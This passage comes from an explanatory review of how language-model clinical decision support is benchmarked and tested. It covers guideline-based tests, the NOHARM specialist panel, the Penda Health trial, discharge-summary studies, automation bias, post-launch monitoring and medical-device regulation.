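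Some of the doctors' departures from the guidelines were probably justified, and others may result from the scoring. The doctors followed the painkiller guideline in 98.9% of patients with an inflamed gallbladder, but in only 36.7% of the 49 patients with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The same hospital probably doesn't treat pain well in one disease and badly in the other. Patients may have had reasons to go without the drug, or the rule for diverticulitis may be too strict.

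Researchers can also use guidelines to produce test cases in bulk. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, built 42,353 cases from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. They gave 16 models the relevant guideline and checked whether each model followed its steps. This was still difficult for the models. But a case written from a guideline always fits that guideline, whereas real patients often have several diseases whose guidelines may conflict.

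Even a clear guideline may allow more than one answer. The ESC tells doctors to consider an anticoagulant at a score of 1, so a benchmark should accept both giving and withholding it. Correct advice also depends on applying the guideline to correct facts. Applying it to the man's two notes from 2026 would give a score of zero and the wrong advice.

### Original reports and prepared summaries

By early 2025, several studies had found that LLMs made treatment choices similar to those of expert teams after researchers had extracted the important facts from the record. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much this preparation had helped.

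The study used the records of 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A team of heart specialists in Berlin had chosen open surgery for 24 of them and a new valve delivered by catheter for 56. The choice depends mainly on age, surgical risk, other diseases and anatomy. Nine LLMs had to make the same choice, ten times for each patient, under four conditions. The original reports were the two latest discharge letters and the results of three heart examinations. Physicians wrote the summaries by hand and included only facts relevant to the decision.

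| What the model received | Agreement with the heart team (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Original reports | −0.47 to 0.22 |
| Original reports and a guideline summary | 0.40 for the best model; little change for the others |
| Physicians' case summary | Much higher for most models |
| Case summary and a guideline summary | Up to 0.63 |

A program that always chose the catheter would agree with the team on 70% of patients but have a kappa of 0. If a model chose each treatment as often as the team did, a kappa of 0.22 would mean agreement on about 67% of patients, and 0.63 would mean about 84%. So the best result with original reports was hardly better than choosing a treatment without reading them. With those reports, nearly all the models chose the catheter too often, and GPT-3.5 gave no usable answer in up to 54% of cases.

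Adding the guideline to the original reports clearly helped only DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the study, whose kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.40. Not knowing the guideline therefore does not fully explain the models' errors. In one case, Google's PaLM 2 had the guideline summary and the reports of a 56-year-old man with very low surgical risk, but it applied a correct rule to invented facts. It recommended the catheter because of his "severe frailty" and previous heart surgery, neither of which he had. In a successful case, GPT-4 found an enlarged aorta in the patient's scan report and correctly chose surgery.

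Roeschl and colleagues conclude that the format of the input matters most. The results support this, but the summaries did more than reduce the amount of text to read. They followed the heart team's own form, which includes surgical risk scores. That form was not among the original reports, so a model given those reports may have lacked some facts. The form also showed which facts were relevant, and selecting those takes medical knowledge. The study does not separate these effects from reading ability.

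The researchers also wrote a simple program that followed the guideline's flowchart. With summaries and guideline text, the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek-R1 only matched it, so an LLM may add little to this particular decision once somebody has extracted the facts. The researchers suggested having LLMs extract the facts and an ordinary program make the decision, as the later Berlin system for stroke risk does.

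The nine models are all old now, and the German reports may have put some of them at a disadvantage, so the kappas are weak evidence of how today's models would perform. But the comparison of original reports with summaries is easy to repeat, and a treatment benchmark that supplies only summaries doesn't test the reading of original reports, which caused most of the difficulty here.

### Abdominal pain, in 2024 and now

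Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, ran a much larger test using MIMIC records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain, all of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. A model first read the history of the illness. It could then request an examination, laboratory tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. MIMIC's rules barred the team from sending the data to outside companies, so they tested only models they could download, all based on Meta's Llama 2.

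When the models received all the information at once, they diagnosed a subset of 80 patients correctly 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 89% for four doctors. On the full set, the three models that could also request information did worse when they had to request it. For example, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%.

Hager and colleagues scored the model on each guideline-recommended treatment only in patients who had actually received that treatment and whom the model had diagnosed correctly.

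| Disease and treatment | How often the three models recommended it |
|---|---|
| Appendicitis: removing the appendix | 97–98% |
| Appendicitis: antibiotics | 6–26% |
| Inflamed gallbladder: antibiotics | 33–79% |
| Diverticulitis: antibiotics | 86–97% |
| Diverticulitis: later colonoscopy to check for cancer | 5–19% |
| Pancreatitis: draining infected tissue | 0% (7 or 8 patients per model) |

The models usually named the obvious treatment and left out the rest of the plan. The scoring could detect only such omissions. A model that recommended every treatment to every patient would have scored 100%, because the scoring did not penalize unnecessary operations.

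The models were also sensitive to changes that should not matter. Presenting the same examination, laboratory and scan results in a different order changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Its accuracy on gallbladder inflammation rose by 18.5 points when it received only the scan reports instead of all the information. No order was best for all the diseases, so a doctor would have needed to guess the diagnosis to choose the best order.

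Newer models have improved on some of these points. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, three recent models prescribed antibiotics according to the guideline in 92% to 98% of patients with an inflamed gallbladder. The scoring differs from Hager's, but that difference can't explain all of such a large gain. Some recent models still leave out routine supportive care. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids according to the guideline in 97.8% of these patients, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 71.8%, and the open models GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5 in only 13.7% and 4.5%. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) rebuilds Hager's test with more admissions, more diseases and stricter case selection, which should allow broader comparisons.

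The most impressive recent results are in diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft published a newer study of the system in *Science* in October 2026, and Microsoft AI summarizes that study in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time there, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The Llama 2 models had done worse when they had to gather information for themselves, but MAI-DxO gathers it better than physicians do.

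Simulated diagnosis differs from choosing treatment based on notes. A diagnostic case has one confirmed answer, whereas a treatment plan has many parts and often several acceptable versions. In a simulated case, the system receives the findings it asks for, but a system searching the invented man's record for earlier illness would find "PMH nil" twice before it found the letter from 2017. His diagnosis is also not in doubt. MAI-DxO might well handle his case, but simulated diagnosis does not test whether it can.

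### NOHARM and its panel of specialists

An expert panel can judge decisions that no guideline covers and grade how bad a mistake would be. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues presented the most thorough benchmark of this kind, NOHARM, in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and have revised it several times since. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Physicians sampled from 4,356 recent consultations and picked 149 candidates. They changed details to protect the patients' identities and kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved. The final set has ten cases in each of ten specialties.

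In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs.

To score such answers, the team needed a list of everything a doctor might reasonably or unreasonably do. Eight LLMs proposed 17,278 actions, which the team merged into 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then graded each action without seeing one another's grades:

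| Grade | Meaning | If the system gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Should be recommended | Severe, moderate or mild harm from leaving it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | No harm counted |
| 3, 2, 1 | Should not be recommended | Mild, moderate or severe harm from doing it |

In NOHARM, an error counts as severe only if all three physicians graded it as severe; otherwise it moves down one level. The grades for clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. The physicians agreed much more closely than radiologists did when grading the severity of wrong answers, probably because the NOHARM physicians judged a specific action for a specific patient.

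The main score is an F1 that weights mild, moderate and severe errors by 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a panel graded three actions for the man with atrial fibrillation: start an anticoagulant (9), check his kidney function (8) and explain the signs of bleeding (7). Omitting them would be a severe, a moderate and a mild error, respectively. An answer that left out only the anticoagulant would have a recall of 9/33, or 0.27, while one that left out only the explanation would have a recall of 32/33, or 0.97. Ordinary recall would be 0.67 for both.

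NOHARM's weights improve on ordinary F1, but they do not measure how much worse one harm is than another. The team searched a grid of possible weights for a region where the ranking of models stayed stable, and chose the lowest weights that met its criterion. Calculating net benefit would require someone to decide how many unnecessary tests are worth one avoided severe error, and the weights do not provide that number.

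The list may also omit actions that none of the eight LLMs proposed, and a system cannot lose marks for leaving out or recommending an action that is not on the list. An LLM matches each answer to the list. In an earlier version of the paper, it agreed with three physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.78).

### Severe errors and the cost of doing nothing

An earlier version covered 28 LLMs and reported potential for severe harm in up to 22.6% of cases. The July 2026 version covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, and reports rates from 2.9% to 24.6%. These rates measure how often advice could cause severe harm if a doctor followed it, on cases the team selected, so they do not estimate how many patients are harmed in practice.

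Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who reassures every patient and does nothing. That plan had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system made severe errors in about two thirds as many cases, and the best in about one thirteenth as many. The comparison is useful because a patient who waits months for a specialist may get no treatment in the meantime. But a primary care doctor without AI rarely does nothing, so the 37% is a minimum standard for the systems and not an estimate of harm in ordinary care.

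More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions: the systems often left out something essential but seldom recommended something dangerous. The exact share depends partly on the scoring, because an action that an answer implies but does not state can count as an omission. Shorter answers also leave out more. The clinical tools did well without being asked for a complete plan, but general models did better when the prompt asked for one, so how safe a model looks can depend on how the user phrases the question.

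A benchmark in which most of the severe errors are omissions also rewards long lists of tests. NOHARM limits this by lowering the recall of overlong answers and by counting inappropriate actions against precision. But it does not count cost, because the physicians graded only medical harm to the patient. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. A system could therefore do well on NOHARM and still make recommendations that are too expensive for a hospital to follow.

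### How finely NOHARM can rank systems

NOHARM has 1,100 items, but only 100 separate cases. The other 1,000 are variants, each with a changed detail that specialists judged irrelevant to the recommendations. They test whether a system's advice stays the same when it should. They add much less information about its average performance, because a system that fails a case tends to fail its variants too. If m items belong to each case and their results have a correlation of ρ, n items are worth about

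n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The paper gives ρ as 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 items per case, the 1,100 items are therefore worth between about 116 and 183 independent cases. A difference of two or three points between leading systems could easily be chance.

Companies have nevertheless advertised their ranks. Mullie (2026), who heads medical AI at Doximity, promotes the company's tool in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. AMBOSS, which sells a rival tool, also advertises ranking first, possibly in a different version of the ranking. In the July version, the clinical tools' rates of severe harm did not differ significantly.

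To guard against systems being trained on the test cases, the team published 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. It then built two systems that were deliberately given the public answers, one in its prompt and the other in its training data. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the ranked systems showed this pattern.

Scores on general and medical benchmarks predicted NOHARM scores fairly well across all the models in the earlier version. Scores on a typical benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation in F1 and 53% of the variation in severe-error rates, but among the better half of the models they accounted for 20% and 9%. Wu and colleagues infer that other benchmarks are of little use for judging safety among the top models. They may be right, but correlations usually shrink when the range of scores narrows, even if the underlying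 relation is unchanged, and noise from using only 100 cases lowers them further. Either way, a hospital choosing among leading models can't rely on general benchmarks to find the safest one.

The main drawback of this approach is the specialists' time it takes. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) instead used a jury of five small language models to grade harm. The jury flagged 13.4% of one model's answers to MedQA questions as critical. But the five models differed widely in what they graded as harmful, and one of them had written the answers. The jury's figures are hard to compare with grades from specialists who judged particular treatments for particular patients.

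### Physicians with and without AI

A randomized study of 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine, also used the NOHARM cases. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and use any resource, including commercial AI tools, for the last two. The same LLM judge scored all 606 plans against the same list of graded actions.

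Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but the improvement was small compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the best models working alone. One reason is that many physicians barely used the assistant. They sent it at least one message for 222 of the 404 plans where it was available, though for half of the 404 they could also use another tool. Those who did use it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. The transcripts also show that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out of the plan.

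The team also calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own. These combined plans scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone. Merging two lists always helps recall, but F1 also penalizes inappropriate actions, so the physicians must have supplied some good advice that the model had missed.

The gap between physicians and models probably overstates the difference in clinical ability. A busy physician may not write down a step that seems obvious, such as telling the patient when to come back, and the scoring would count it as an omission. Consistent with this, physicians' errors were more often in counseling and less often in diagnosis than the models' errors. LLMs had also proposed the actions on the list, so the list may suit the way LLMs write plans. The evidence that access to AI helps physicians is more convincing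 than the comparison with models alone, because assignment was random and physicians wrote all the plans, so the same biases applied to each condition. However, the study measured this benefit only in written plans, for patients whom nobody in the study treated, and only a trial in live care can show whether it extends to patients' health.

No one in the study had to search a record either, because the primary care doctor had already chosen the facts to send, much as the physicians in Berlin did when they wrote their summaries. If the doctor of the man with atrial fibrillation had written "no past medical history" in the question, the specialists would have graded an anticoagulant as inappropriate. A system that agreed with them would have received a perfect score, even though the man would still have had his TIA.

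## Testing the system with clinicians and monitoring it in use

Software changes a patient's treatment only through what clinicians do with its output. They may check it, trust it too much or ignore it, and a test on stored records can't show which. Suppose that 100 patients with atrial fibrillation have each had a TIA that only one old letter mentions. Doctors working alone open the right letter for 60 of them, and a program finds 90 of the TIAs. If the doctors' misses and the program's misses are unrelated, the result depends on how the doctors use the program:

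| What the doctors do | TIAs they know about |
|---|---|
| Ignore the program | 60 |
| Search as before, and believe half of the reports that are new to them | 78 |
| Stop searching and rely on the program | 90 |
| Search as before, and follow up every report | 96 |

The program's recall is 0.90 in every row. Clinicians who rely on it completely find six fewer TIAs than in the last row, but still do much better than if they ignored it. If the program found only 50 TIAs, relying on it completely would be worse than having no program.

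An offline test also can't show whether the software saves time, because checking its output takes time. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

### Silent running, pilots and randomized trials

Hospitals can answer these questions in stages, starting with the study that exposes patients to the least risk.

| Study | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
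|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software reads live records, but clinicians don't see its output | Accuracy on the notes available when the decision is due; technical faults | How clinicians react |
| Supervised pilot | A few clinicians use it while others review the output | How often they use and edit it; time taken; frequent hazards | What would have happened without it |
| Randomized trial | Chance decides which clinicians or patients get it | Effects on care, and on health if the trial is large enough | Rare harms; later versions; other hospitals |

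Silent running can reveal problems that tests on stored records miss. For example, a letter from another clinic may reach the man's file a week after his doctors decide about the anticoagulant, but a test set built later would include it. The hospital also needs a rule for cases where the silent program finds a TIA that the doctors have missed. Somebody should tell the doctors, and the researchers then have to record that the program influenced this patient's care.

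Pilots tend to attract keen users, so use per person may fall when a system is released more widely. In the Belgian deployment that Yuksel describes, 28 physicians from nine specialties had 482 conversations with the assistant in a one-month pilot, or about 17 each. After the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three per user per month. Some users probably joined partway through this period, so the true drop may be smaller.

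Trials usually randomize clinicians instead of patients, because a doctor who has learned something from the software will also apply it to the next patient, even if that patient is in the control group. Randomizing clinicians reduces the information each patient adds, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If 103 clinicians each treat about 91 patients, and the outcomes of one clinician's patients have a correlation of only 0.01, the roughly 9,350 patients provide as much information as about 4,900 independent ones.

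### Penda Health in Kenya

The largest live test of an LLM that reads clinicians' notes took place at Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Penda's first LLM tool gave a second opinion when a clinician asked for one. According to OpenAI, which supplied the model for the later version, Penda reviewed 100 of the first tool's outputs and found none harmful. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a harm rate of up to about 3%. The later version, AI Consult, checks the notes in the background and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem.

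*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports on about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the AI Consult tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and all who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an almost identical tool in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and analyzed 9,347 patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the result was more likely with the tool.

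| Effect on | Measure | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Comprehensive note | 1.68 (1.24–2.27) |
| Documentation | Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Documentation | Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Clinicians' decisions | Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Clinicians' decisions | New diagnosis of hypertension | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
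| Patients' health | Treatment failure | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Patients' health | Death or hospital admission | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

The officers' notes clearly improved. Their care may have improved too, but the evidence for that is weaker because the experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans from the notes, so an officer who made the right diagnosis but recorded it badly would get a low rating. Measures of specific decisions, such as prescribing, showed no improvement, though some covered few patients.

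The evidence that the tool improved patients' health is weak. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, yet the odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers, was 0.77, in favor of the tool. Adjusting makes sense because the two groups came from very different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. But the direction of the result depends on the adjustment, and the interval around the odds ratio includes no effect. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

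The trial showed no sign of harm either. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. But detecting a modest difference in deaths and admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, so the trial can't rule out rare harms.

One reason for the small effect may be that the officers often didn't follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these involved neutral or unsafe outputs, so in at least 634 the advice was good. Physicians in NOHARM's randomized study likewise left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions.

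Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri referred a child to a specialist after the tool checked her work, and the specialist confirmed the diagnosis. "That child would have just gone home," she said. This case shows that the tool can help, but estimating how often it does requires a comparison group.

Little of this applies to the anticoagulant decision. Only 136 of the patients were over 55, and the tool read what the officer had entered during the visit. For the man with the old letter, it would have read "PMH nil" in the admission note and could not have found his TIA.

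### Discharge summaries drafted by software

Software that drafts discharge summaries has to read the notes of a whole stay. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, summarizes the largest recent study, which Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026. The study was retrospective, not a live trial. Doctors compared 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini with the full records of patients admitted to five London hospitals in 2022 and 2023. The doctors were 22 percentage points more likely to accept the model's summaries with minor or no edits. They gave a potential-harm score of 3 or more to 26% of the model's clinical summaries and 45% of the clinicians'. For follow-up plans, the figures were 27% and 52%.

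A Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, gave a less favorable result. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The LLM's summaries were more concise but less complete, and total scores were about the same. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the LLM's. The quality of the clinicians' summaries may explain much of the difference between the two studies. The London clinicians' summaries were poor by the reviewers' own standard, whereas the Dutch physicians' left little room for improvement. A hospital therefore has to compare the software's summaries with those its own doctors write.

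Neither study shows what happens when a busy doctor is given a draft to sign. At Stanford, 11 hospital physicians tried a drafting tool for ten weeks, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They used its text in the final note for 57% of 384 discharges, and missing details were the main concern, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The physicians reported less burnout, but Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) adds that they saved less time than they thought. In a Dutch pilot, 25 residents and physician assistants generated 379 drafts in nine weeks (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, 2026). Both pilots show that clinicians will use such drafts, but without random assignment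 we can't tell how much of any change the software caused.

The gap between perceived and measured time also appears in studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 of these studies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Many felt less burdened, but the measured time savings were inconsistent. Researchers should therefore measure time from computer logs rather than rely on surveys.

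*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports results for 117 children in a small randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department. The discharge documents for 58 of the children began as LLM drafts, and doctors edited 48 of those drafts.

| Error in the draft | Number | Doctors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement without support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
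| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

Reviewers found no error with serious consequences in any final record, but with only 58 LLM-assisted documents, the true rate could still be about 5%. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups. The error counts are small, and several errors may come from the same document, but the difference in detection is large and easy to explain. A doctor notices a claim about an event that never happened, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like ordinary medical text. For a patient with atrial fibrillation, "MS" could be multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that can rule out the newer anticoagulants. A hospital that only counted edits would see that doctors had changed 83% of the drafts and might conclude that they were checking them well.

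### When clinicians receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Researchers study it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult GPT-4o's real recommendations, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

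Physicians given correct AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The second group's advice was sound in three of the six cases. If they did as well as the first group on those three, they scored about 23 points lower than the first group on the other three. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice do worse than physicians with no advice.

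Linking each answer to its source is supposed to help doctors notice mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw a program's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. The study used the program's actual mistakes rather than planted ones. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

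| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the program | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, program right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, program wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations were therefore useful on average, but physicians usually gave up a correct answer when a wrong one seemed to have a source. Which citations looked supportive was not random, so the table doesn't prove that citations changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the sources cited for it more generously. Visual explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and explanations didn't remove the effect.

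For the man with the old letter, a program could report "no previous stroke or TIA" and link to the "PMH nil" in his admission note, which would seem to confirm the wrong answer. A better display would also list the documents the program had and had not searched.

Reported rates of over-reliance can depend heavily on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a study of images rather than text, reports that pathologists harmfully adopted wrong AI predictions in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the program was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the pathologists harmfully adopted 10% of its errors. The second rate is more useful to a hospital whose program makes errors more often.

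### Monitoring after launch

Hospitals often monitor a system by adding a feedback button and waiting for complaints. In the Belgian hospital, users gave less feedback after the launch than during the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that routine use discourages voluntary reporting. A drop in reports is therefore not evidence that errors fell. Users also can't report errors they don't notice, including most omissions.

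A monitoring team needs a random sample of outputs to estimate the error rate. It can then add outputs that are more likely to be wrong, such as those for patients with very long records, those that conflict with the diagnosis codes, and drafts that a doctor signed within seconds. As in any benchmark with added cases, the team should report results for the random and added outputs separately. It should also keep each original draft to compare with the signed version and see which errors the doctor missed.

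The reviewers should be clinicians who were not treating the patient, and they should answer the question from the record before they see the software's answer. At half an hour per record, reviewing 200 records a month takes 100 hours of clinician time. Hudson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, trained language models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, so that software could do some of this work. Such a monitor can grade every document, but clinicians still have to check its grades, especially if it uses the same model as the software it is grading.

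The hospital should decide before launch what will make it suspend the software. One event may be enough, such as a summary that contains another patient's history. For more common errors, the hospital needs a threshold. Suppose it checks 200 outputs each month and suspends the software if 12 or more contain a clinically significant error. If 3% of outputs normally contain such an error, a sample will have six on average, and the chance of a false alarm is about 2% in any month. If the error rate doubles to 6%, the chance of detecting the change is only 54% in the first month and 79% within two. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

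An update can introduce new misses even when the average score stays the same. If the old and new versions each find 90 of 100 TIAs but miss different patients, the new one could miss up to ten that the old one found. Before switching, the hospital should run both versions on the same private test records, compare the results patient by patient, and run the new version on live records without showing clinicians its output. The same applies to changes in settings, such as the two-year limit Duke put on its record search in 2026.

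Systems that carry out several steps on their own need more detailed logs. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) call for testing such systems' safety and resource use as well as their final output. When a system searches records, the log should show which notes it opened.

### What the rules ask for

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device in the United States. To qualify, software must work with medical information and must not analyze medical images or signals such as ECG traces. It must also support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each recommendation and not rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. A program that shows the doctor the 2017 letter beside its advice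 is more likely to qualify than one that shows only a score. But the dermatology experiment suggests that seeing the basis for a recommendation doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, describes ADVOCATE, a three-year federal program to build the first FDA-authorized autonomous agent for patients with cardiovascular disease, which would act without a clinician. The program also aims to make the FDA define how it will authorize such systems.

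The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment at least in class IIa, which means an independent body has to assess it. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm, as wrong advice on anticoagulants plausibly could. Manufacturers have to provide a clinical evaluation and keep collecting safety data once the product is on the market, but they don't have to run a randomized trial for every product. The EU's AI Act adds duties for such devices, including human oversight by people who are aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by a year.

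A tool that drafts discharge summaries at Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, is a Class I device, Britain's lowest-risk class. It was in use by April 2026, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026). *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports that senior doctors warned in February that such summaries could lose clinically relevant information.

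Reporting guidelines are separate from these laws. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early live studies of decision support, CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomized trials of AI, and TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that use LLMs. Researchers who follow them report details such as the software version, how clinicians used it and what errors occurred, but following them is not evidence that the software is useful.

### Whether to demand a trial

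Penda's experience is a good argument for trials. The earlier study found fewer errors, and its clinicians were convinced the system helped, but the randomized trial found no clear benefit to patients. Without the trial, Penda might reasonably have assumed that patients were benefiting.

Critics usually object that trials take too long, and GPT-4o was out of date by the time the Penda results appeared in the summer of 2026. Much of that delay came from analysis and publication. The trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for only 14 days, but Agweyu and colleagues submitted the paper five months after enrollment ended, and the journal took almost six more months to accept it. Researchers could shorten this delay by releasing results early.

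Recruiting enough patients is a harder problem. Suppose a trial tests software that looks for old TIAs, and all its patients clearly need an anticoagulant. If the software raises the share who get one from 70% to 78%, and the drug lowers the yearly risk of stroke from 3% to 1%, the share of patients who have a stroke each year would fall from 1.60% to 1.44%. The trial would need about 92,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but only about 470 in each to detect the rise in prescriptions, or somewhat more if it randomized doctors.

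The smaller trial is enough if other trials have already shown that the treatment works in such patients, as they have for anticoagulants in people at high risk of stroke. Researchers should still count major bleeds and check that the software doesn't increase prescriptions for patients who shouldn't have the drug. They can't rely on the smaller trial for software that gives general advice in primary care, because no single treatment links that software to patients' health.

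A trial also costs less if the hospital plans to introduce the software anyway. The hospital can choose at random which wards get it first, then use its ordinary records to compare prescriptions between those wards and the others until they all have it. Requiring a trial for every model update would be impractical, and for most updates unnecessary, since a benchmark and a silent run can show whether the new version still finds the TIAs. But if an update changes what doctors see, for instance from a link to the old letter to a recommendation to prescribe, they may respond differently, and the earlier trial's result can't be assumed to hold.
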